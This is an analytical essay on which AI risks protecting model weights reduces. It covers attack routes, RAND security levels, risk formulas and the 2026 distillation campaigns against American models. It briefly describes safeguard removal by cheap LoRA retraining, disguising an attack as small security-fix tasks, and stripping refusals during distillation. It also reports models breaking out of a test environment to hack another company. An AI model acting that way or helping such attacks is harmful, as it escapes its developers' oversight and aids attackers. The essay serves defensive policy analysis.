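# Which AI risks does protecting model weights reduce?

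## Model weights, theft and the other routes to harm

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they determine what the model can do. Anyone with the file that holds them and enough computers can run the model and alter it. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore guard this file closely. Weight security refers to the measures that stop people or AI systems from copying or altering the file without permission.

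The usual argument for securing model weights is that a thief with a copy could ask it for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, and no filter would block the request. But theft is only one route to harm, and securing the weights doesn't stop a customer who pays for an account and lies about the purpose. How much risk weight security removes depends on the likely route to each harm, which may well differ between biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control.

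### What a thief gets

A language model turns a text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights over many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and takes most of the computing.

Running a finished model costs far less than training it. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, but the gap explains why theft is appealing. According to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a thief could in some cases use the full model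 at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. People who use ChatGPT or Claude send text to servers where other programs run alongside the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model from the system, which adds a user interface, data connections and safety filters. One program may check the request, another may check the answer, and a third may keep a log that staff can search for abuse. These programs are separate from the weights and run on machines the developer controls, so someone who copies only the weights does not get them.

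A stolen model keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse dangerous requests, because that training is stored in the weights. But it offers little protection against someone who can change them. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes how researchers rented a single graphics processor for about $200 and bypassed the safety features of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. They kept the cost low by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama 2 is weak by present standards, and a frontier model would cost more to retrain, but a thief can try one method after another unobserved.

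According to RAND, a thief needs two more things to turn stolen weights into a working service. The first is the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and it is small enough to memorize. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

The second is computing power, which some thieves have far more of than others. Frontier models take up terabytes. Running one copy of a two-terabyte model would require at least eleven accelerator chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, which a well-funded gang could probably rent. A large hacking campaign or an automated research programme might require thousands of copies working at once, and that would take something closer to a data centre.

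The thief will also lack much of the surrounding software, such as tools for browsing the web or running programs, and the staff who know how to use the model well. The thief won't get updates either, so the stolen model will fall behind when the developer releases a better one. Falling behind probably matters more for attacks on well-defended networks, where the defenders also have new models, than for tasks that need a fixed body of knowledge, such as growing a known pathogen.

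### Eight routes to harm

Sanctioned deployment is any use the developer permits, whether by customers, selected partners or its own staff. Much of the possible harm comes through such use, and some comes through routes that involve neither the developer's permission nor stolen weights.

| Route | How the harm comes about | Can weight security close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through an account | A customer gets the model to help with an attack, often by disguising the request. | No |
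| Use of a stolen account | An attacker takes over somebody else's login or access key and uses the model under that name. | No |
| Theft of weights | Somebody copies the file and runs the model elsewhere. | Yes |
| Open release | The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download and alter them for good. | No |
| Distillation | Another developer trains a model on this one's answers and so gains some of its abilities. | No |
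| Misuse by insiders | Staff or managers turn the model to harmful ends with access they already hold. | Only where they copy or alter the weights |
| A model acting on its own | The model takes harmful steps that nobody asked for. | Only where it copies or alters weights |
| Tampering with weights | Somebody changes the weights so that the model misbehaves for its rightful users. | Yes, though not if the damage comes in through the training data |

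The entries are partial because protection depends on what the insider or the model does. The safeguards against other thieves also apply to an engineer who steals the weights, but not to a manager who orders staff to use the model for something harmful, because the manager doesn't copy the weights. Similarly, a model has to get past weight security to send its own weights to an outside server, but not to do damage from the developer's machines.

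Real cases show several routes to harm that weight security leaves open. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the hackers split the work into small tasks and presented it as fixing security flaws. The higher levels of weight security are meant to keep out state-backed hackers, but this group carried out its attacks without the weights.

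In September 2026, US officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). In July, OpenAI blamed its own models for breaking out of a test environment and hacking another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press).

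### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report is the usual benchmark for weight security. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways to reach the weights or get closer to them.

The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Several are ordinary hacking, through unpatched software, stolen passwords or a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others involve hardware, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of a device. A foreign intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or plant a job applicant. The most extreme vectors are armed break-in and military takeover. The list also includes distillation, although a company can train on a model's answers without access to its weights.

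*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. With experts' help, it scores how feasible each attack vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic protection. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for the three lower classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company could therefore ignore those eight if it worried only about criminals and not about states.

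Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on these scores, one for each class of attacker. A defence against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose corresponding attackers could use that vector, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, a commercial cloud provider's data centres |
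| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
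| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Intelligence agencies and top state-sponsored groups, which can run over 100 such operations a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations to which such a state gives priority | A completely isolated network for storage, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

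*Securing AI Model Weights* sets a weaker standard for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, or most of their operations, while at SL5 it is enough that one could plausibly claim this. The report also concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 would therefore need more argument than a claim to have reached SL2.

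The limit on output at SL4 is one of the few measures specific to weights, and it relies on the file being large. Suppose the hardware lets no more than one gigabyte an hour leave the machines that hold the weights. A thief would then need 2,000 hours, nearly twelve weeks, to move two terabytes, and the defenders would have that long to notice. The experts disagreed about this measure too, with some calling such limits highly useful and cheap and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

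Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, since each category can be an independent path to the weights. Good software security, for example, does not help against a corrupt engineer with access. The scale is also narrower than weight security as a whole, because RAND's report focused on theft and copying. It described tampering and the misuse of legitimate access as important but outside its scope.

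### Where the leading developers stand

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the assessments, saying RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems.

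That objection has some force, because an outsider cannot see how a company has configured its interfaces to the weights or how many people can approve a transfer, and those details matter a lot at SL3. But the rating fits what Anthropic has published. Faisal writes that in an August 2026 risk report, the company called its security insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and placed sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws "out of scope". The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a company that excludes sophisticated ones arguably does not quite meet it.

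Other outside assessments agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security for internal models, puts frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports her view that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening supply chains and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the companies' work. The best current guess is therefore that both companies can keep out most criminals but probably not a determined state.

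OpenAI and Anthropic are working to guard against insiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. RAND's list includes this kind of planted applicant.

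### The record of thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have become public in the year since.

However, RAND lists one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of the weights of models that ranked among the best at the time: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases, a copy that the developer had already given to outsiders spread, so nobody had to break into a data centre.

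The absence of a known theft is decent evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but weak evidence that intelligence services have not. A criminal gang would probably try to sell or use the model, and somebody would notice. A state would keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intruders of this kind also often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

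Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 showed the kind of pressure these companies are under. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, noted that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, so this was a test of the defences rather than a theft.

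The other case involved an insider. On 30 September searchers found a recording device in an OpenAI executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors charged with trying to intercept conversations. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the company as having "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. A judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). A microphone cannot capture terabytes of weights, but it can record people discussing an architecture or a research result, which weight security does not protect.

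### Three kinds of remedy

Weight security is one of three kinds of remedy. Another is deployment controls, which limit permitted use through refusals, input and output filters, identity checks, monitoring, and release to selected customers only. Developers plan for weight security and deployment controls separately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, treats them as distinct components.

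Societal defences are measures taken outside the AI developer that make an attack fail or do less damage, whatever model the attacker used. Examples include software patches, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter urging businesses and governments to prepare for AI-enabled hacking and fix weaknesses in their own software, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

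Deployment controls work only while the developer runs the model, so stealing the weights removes nearly all of them at once. The stronger the controls, the more an attacker gains by stealing the weights to avoid them. If the controls are weak, an attacker with an account can already do much of what a stolen copy would allow, and better weight security adds little protection.

Societal defences do not depend on how an attacker got access to a model. A patched server resists the same attack whether the attacker used an account, a stolen copy or an open model. The weakness of these defences is that they vary widely between harms. A software company can sometimes release a patch within days, a new vaccine takes months at best, and it is hard to say what the equivalent of a patch would be for manipulation.

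## How to tell whether theft or permitted use matters more

A developer deciding what to spend on weight security, or a government deciding what to require, has to compare it with deployment controls for a particular harm, most naturally by how much risk each removes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses an international safety standard's definition of risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Weight security and deployment controls both mainly lower the probability, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes them in terms of probability.

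Five questions go a long way towards settling which of them matters more for a given harm:

1. Who can steal the weights, and do those actors want this harm?
2. What could they do without stealing?
3. Does the harm need one copy of the model or large computing power?
4. Would a thief pass the weights on?
5. Can society adapt before the ability is common?

### Who could steal the weights, and what they would gain

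The people able to steal frontier weights are mostly not the people who want to carry out a mass attack. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on this difference when it recommends a security level for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons. The actors who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of OC3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders in the scale developed by Nevo and colleagues at RAND. A state that could steal the weights probably already employs trained biologists, and it has reason to fear a pathogen that could reach its own population. Actors able to steal weights are much more likely to want them for espionage or for catching up in AI.

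Analysts often leave these assumptions about the attacker unstated. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they record six attributes of the attacker before testing a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. These attributes describe what an attacker can do but leave out motive, which matters here because the most capable thieves may have no interest in causing the harm in question.

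Even a willing and able thief gains only the abilities they couldn't get without stealing the weights. A state with an equally good model of its own gains little, as does a fraudster whose requests look innocent enough that the model would answer them all through an ordinary account. A thief may also get the same abilities by stealing something other than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to obtain a developer's research ideas, and a person can convey some of those ideas in a brief conversation.

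Computing power further limits who could exploit a stolen model. A novice who wants advice on growing a pathogen needs at most one copy of the model, but a thief without a data centre could do little to automate AI research with one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible users of a published model into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the company that built the model. It concludes that, for the largest models, the cost of running and retraining concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

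That conclusion holds only until somebody shares the results. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to run. A thief could do the same, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives this as a reason to protect weights. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users can pass weights directly from one computer to another even if the developer objects.

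It is harder to predict whether a thief would share the weights. A criminal might sell copies. A state would usually keep them to itself to preserve its advantage, but it could lose them through a careless contractor or to another country's hackers, or publish them to damage the developer's business. The chance of either is probably low for most states, but a leak would give the model to people who could never have stolen it.

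The last question is how long preventing a theft would keep the ability from spreading. If other developers will publish similar models some months later, preventing the theft only delays the spread. The delay helps a lot if defenders use it. Google recommends the same security level for models that could help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons, but its reasoning about defence differs between the two. It says automated cyber-defence could respond to a stolen hacking model, whereas defences against some biological and chemical threats are difficult to build. Tse and colleagues make the acceptable level of risk depend on society's resilience, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable once defences improve.

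### The two formulas

The answers fit into a short formula:

> Risk removed by better security = sum over actors of (fall in the chance of theft) × (chance of harm with the weights − chance without) × (loss)

All the chances refer to the same period, such as a year, and the loss measures the harm in deaths, money or some other unit. An actor adds nothing to the sum if they could never steal the weights or would not use them for this harm. "Chance without" covers everything the actor could do through counterfactual access, meaning accounts, open models and human experts. A lack of computing power lowers the chance of harm with the weights.

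This version leaves out people who get the weights from the thief, so it needs a second term:

> Risk removed by preventing leaks = sum over thieves of (fall in the chance of theft) × (chance that the thief leaks the file) × (extra expected loss from everyone who then gets it)

For each person the leak reaches, the extra expected loss is again the chance that they cause harm with the weights minus the chance that they cause it without them, multiplied by the size of the loss. The total is the sum over all these people. For harms that amateurs want to cause but states do not, nearly all the value of security comes from preventing this loss.

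The formula for deployment controls has the same shape:

> Risk removed by deployment controls = sum over actors of (fall in the chance of getting round the safeguards) × (chance of harm with the model's full help − chance without) × (loss)

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a more detailed version of this. They estimate yearly risk as the expected number of attempts, times the damage from a successful one, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. To find the harm that the AI assistant adds, they subtract the risk in a world without the assistant from the risk in a world with the assistant and its safeguards.

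In this model, a safeguard delays an attacker. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and an unguarded AI model would supply ten a day, so the novice would finish in ten days. If getting round the filters takes another forty days in total, the novice needs fifty days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will have given up by then. The "chance of getting round the safeguards" in the simpler formula is roughly the share who would persist for all fifty days.

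Societal defences affect the other terms in both formulas by lowering either the loss or the chance that an attempt succeeds. A vaccine that halved the deaths from an attack would also halve the risk that security and filters could remove, so there is less reason to pay for either when societal defences against a harm are good.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that better security cuts a state's chance of stealing a model from 20% to 5% over a year. The state doesn't want a biological attack, but there is a 10% chance that it would leak a model it stole. A leak would raise the chance that novices carry out a biological attack from 0.1% to 0.5%. The better security then reduces the risk of such an attack by 15% × 10% × 0.4 percentage points, or 0.006 percentage points.

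Suppose the developer instead spends the money on a filter that cuts novices' chance of getting round the safeguards from 20% to 5%. This removes 15% × 0.4 percentage points, or 0.06 percentage points, which is ten times as much as security removes. The filter acts directly on novices, who already are or could become customers. Security helps only if a state would otherwise have stolen the model and then let it out, which is unlikely.

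The result is very different for an unreleased model that automates AI research. Suppose a state that had the weights would run the model in its own data centres, raising the state's chance of causing some dangerous outcome from 2% to 10%. Security would then reduce the risk by 15% × 8 percentage points, or 1.2 percentage points. A filter on customers' requests would not reduce it, because an unreleased model has no customers.

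| Measure and harm | Fall in the chance of access | Chance of a leak | Rise in the chance of harm | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security, biological attack by novices | 15 points | 10% | 0.4 points | 0.006 points |
| Customer filter, biological attack by novices | 15 points | Does not apply | 0.4 points | 0.06 points |
| Weight security, unreleased research model | 15 points | Not needed; the state uses the model itself | 8 points | 1.2 points |
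| Customer filter, unreleased research model | None | Does not apply | 8 points | None |

The table does not account for how bad each outcome would be. This does not affect comparisons within one harm, but the 1.2 points for the research model and the 0.06 for the biological filter cannot be compared without estimating the severity of each outcome.

The example also simplifies by treating security and filters as separate. If novices have a 20% chance of getting round the filter anyway, a leak gives them something new only in the other 80% of cases, so security removes 0.0048 points rather than 0.006. With the better filter, it removes 0.0057. Good filters therefore make weight security more valuable, though only slightly in this example.

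The comparison also depends on how long each failure lasts, because a developer can repair a filter but can't undo a leak. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable threshold, and they assume that a developer could respond within one month. If a leaked model stayed useful to novices for three years, each year of better security would remove about three times as much risk, or 0.018 points. The filter would still remove more risk than the security, but only about three times as much.

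### Why open models shrink both benefits

If someone else publishes an equally capable model, novices have a 0.5% chance of carrying out an attack without stealing anything or getting past a filter. The protected model then doesn't raise their chance, so the formulas for the value of security and the value of the filter both give zero. An open model that is nearly as good, and raises novices' chance to 0.4%, would reduce each value by three-quarters.

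The risk itself has not gone away. It is higher than before, and societal defences are the main means left of reducing it.

Some developers already compare their models with other companies' models when assessing risk. Google allows weaker security for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with less protection. It also considers the safeguards on other companies' models when judging whether its own release would add much risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found some version of this comparison in at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks.

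Williams and colleagues also explain why the benefit seldom falls to zero. For that to happen, attackers must know that the less protected model exists and can do what they want. They must be able to switch to it easily, and running a large open model is more work than opening an account. They must also gain nothing from using the two models together, which the researchers think is unlikely because models have different strengths. A company may also misjudge its rival's model, because it cannot see all of the rival's safeguards and has a commercial reason to conclude that they are weak.

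The argument applies to misuse but hardly at all to a model that acts on its own. An attacker who has one good model may have little use for a second. But Williams and colleagues observe that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model could double that chance.

Unpublished rival models also matter, because a state needs to steal only one of them. If five companies hold equally capable models and a state has an independent 20% chance of stealing each, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one. If one company cuts its risk of theft to 5%, the state's chance falls only to 61%. If all five do so, it falls to 23%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a technique that works on one company may work on another. But the pattern fits a warning in Google's framework that its recommended security levels will be of limited use to society unless the whole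 frontier industry adopts them.

### Why withholding a model makes theft matter more

If a developer sells accounts to anyone, outsiders can misuse its model mainly by getting around the safeguards or by obtaining the weights. Restricting who can have an account gives fewer outsiders the chance to get around the safeguards, but they could still obtain the weights.

With the invented numbers, theft's share of the risk rises sharply as the developer restricts access. When accounts are on open sale with the weaker filter, misuse through accounts adds 20% × 0.4, or 0.08 percentage points of risk. Theft followed by a leak adds 20% × 10% × 0.4, or 0.008 points, about a tenth of the total. If the developer sells only to customers it has checked, and this cuts novices' chance of getting the model's full help to 1%, accounts add 0.004 points. Theft still adds 0.008, which is now two-thirds of a much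 smaller total. If the developer sells to nobody, all of the remaining outside risk in this example comes from theft.

Withholding the model was still right if safety was the only concern, because it cut the total risk from 0.088 points to 0.008. Google also considers small private deployments potentially much less risky than public ones. But the tighter the restriction, the less further deployment controls can reduce the risk from outsiders, and the more a developer should worry about theft of the weights.

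Withholding a model could raise or lower the risk of theft. The model may sit on fewer machines, with fewer staff and programs able to reach it, which makes it harder to steal. But it is probably better than anything on the market, so a thief gains more from it, and a government that might have bought an account now has more reason to steal the model. Which effect is larger depends on the developer. Neither changes the risk from people and models inside the company, which this calculation leaves out.

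### The marginal-risk framework for open models

The older debate over whether developers should publish weights at all centers on how much a model changes the chance of harm. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, which they define as the extra risk to society from open models compared with closed models, existing technology or some other reference point. For example, a model that can describe a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

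Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models, and then the defences already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The last two are to ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and to set out the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Much of the disagreement about open models came from researchers answering different parts of the question.

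Using the framework in early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models could run on a phone and users could tune them to depict a particular person. They based the judgment about software flaws on the models of the time and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so that judgment needs redoing for today's models.

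In the formulas, publishing the weights is like setting the chances of theft and of a leak to 100%. In the biological example, open release would add the full 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.008 for a closed model with a 20% chance of theft and a 10% chance of a leak. Unlike publication, theft gives the model first to one actor with particular motives and computing power. The five questions therefore cover who the thief is and whether the weights would spread, which an analyst of open release can mostly skip.

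Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot be used to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and that it covers only harms people have already thought of. The formulas here have the same two limits. They do not account for security that slows research or a filter that turns away legitimate biologists, so the measure that removes more risk may still be the worse choice.

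Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. If developers compare each release with the last one, each can look harmless while the total risk grows. For example, ten releases that each add 0.05 points add half a point in total. To avoid this, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring against that.

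*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that European transport rules also use a relative standard, under which a new system may be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline being allowed to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* goes further and calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares this reasoning to that of a careless virus laboratory that takes comfort in there being other careless laboratories.

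That is a fair complaint about using marginal risk to decide whether to build or release a model, but it is weaker against using marginal risk to choose between safeguards. A developer who can afford either a better filter or better weight security needs to know what difference each would make, given the open models that already exist. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a separate question, and the answer should depend on the total risk.

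### Can anyone measure the inputs?

Nobody knows most of these numbers. RAND's scores for attackers estimate how feasible an operation would be, not how often a state will try. There is no confirmed theft on record, so we can't estimate a rate from past cases either. Specialists also disagree about whether a developer can keep a determined state out, or for how long, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on developers' security commitments.

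However, ranking two measures often takes much less information than calculating the risk. In the biological example, the figures for security and for the filter both include the same rise in the chance of an attack and the same loss, so these cancel out when the two are compared. An analyst could be wrong about biological uplift by a factor of ten and still rank the two correctly, because the ranking depends only on whether 15% × 10% is larger or smaller than 15%. Williams and colleagues similarly say of marginal risk in general that comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

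The chance of a leak does not cancel out, so it is worth varying. If it is 50%, five times the original guess, security removes 0.03 points, still only half as much as the filter. The ranking is even more reliable for the unreleased research model, because customer filters remove no risk from a model without customers. That holds even if the rise of 8 percentage points is far too high.

Some inputs can also be estimated. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks an attack into stages and combines past cases, forecasts and interviews in a model with six parameters. These estimates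 are informed guesses about rare events, and they are useful mainly because making them forces people to state their assumptions.

The chance that someone gets round a model's safeguards is easier to measure than the chance that someone steals its weights. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers to extract answers to a fixed set of harmful requests and recording how long they take. A developer can repeat the test every month as new tricks appear. It can also hire people to attack its servers, but they cannot bribe an employee's family or spend two years on an operation, so their results are weaker evidence of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. Developers might put their effort where they can show progress, and so favour filters even for harms where theft matters more.

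Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. It seems better to try a range of values for each input and see whether the ranking changes than to use the most pessimistic value for every input, because a model that always indicates high risk doesn't help a developer choose.

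Preventing theft sometimes reduces biological risk slightly more than improving the developer's filters does. If the filters are already good and novices have only a 2% chance of getting round them, halving that chance to 1% removes 0.004 points of risk, compared with 0.006 from cutting the state's chance of theft. The choice then depends mainly on the chance of a leak, for which there is almost no evidence.

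## How capabilities spread without theft: the 2026 copying campaigns and open models

People can gain a guarded model's abilities without getting its weights. Another developer can copy them by distillation, or somebody can publish an equally capable model. In 2026 both often happened together, because several of the companies that American officials accuse of copying also publish their own weights.

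### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Copying a competitor's model takes the same steps, except that the copier has to get the answers through accounts:

1. The copier picks an ability, such as repairing faulty software, and writes thousands of tasks that call for it.
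2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the repaired software to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers wherever the student is still weak.

Training goes through each stored answer token by token. The student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token the teacher used. The penalty is 3.0 if that probability was 5% and 0.1 if it was 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, so the student gradually learns to write what the teacher would have written.

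Written-out reasoning is especially useful to a copier because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The model then learns from its own attempts as well as from Claude's answers.

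The student mainly gains the abilities that the teacher used in the tasks it was given. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or architecture, and it can't learn from an answer the teacher refused to give. The copier also needs a good model to start from and a lot of computing power.

The teacher's safeguards usually don't carry over either. Filters are programs separate from the model, and a copier can drop any refusals from the training data. Anthropic therefore thinks copied models are unlikely to keep its protections, though a copier could train the student to refuse dangerous requests.

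### The campaigns against American models

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
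| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over many steps |

Anthropic said it had high confidence about which company ran each campaign. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

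In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies, and OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to the list of models copied. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

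The accusation that the companies used fake accounts is stronger than any complaint about distillation, which Anthropic calls legitimate and widely used. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the dispute in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and its post describes the evidence but does not reproduce the logs.

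Some dates in the agencies' document don't match the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3, since DeepSeek released V3.2 that December. The error is a reason not to rely on the document's details, though it doesn't show that the copying didn't happen.

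The evidence that the copying took place is stronger than the evidence of how much it achieved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are under 1% of the total Anthropic reported. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's work, unless DeepSeek took far more from other companies.

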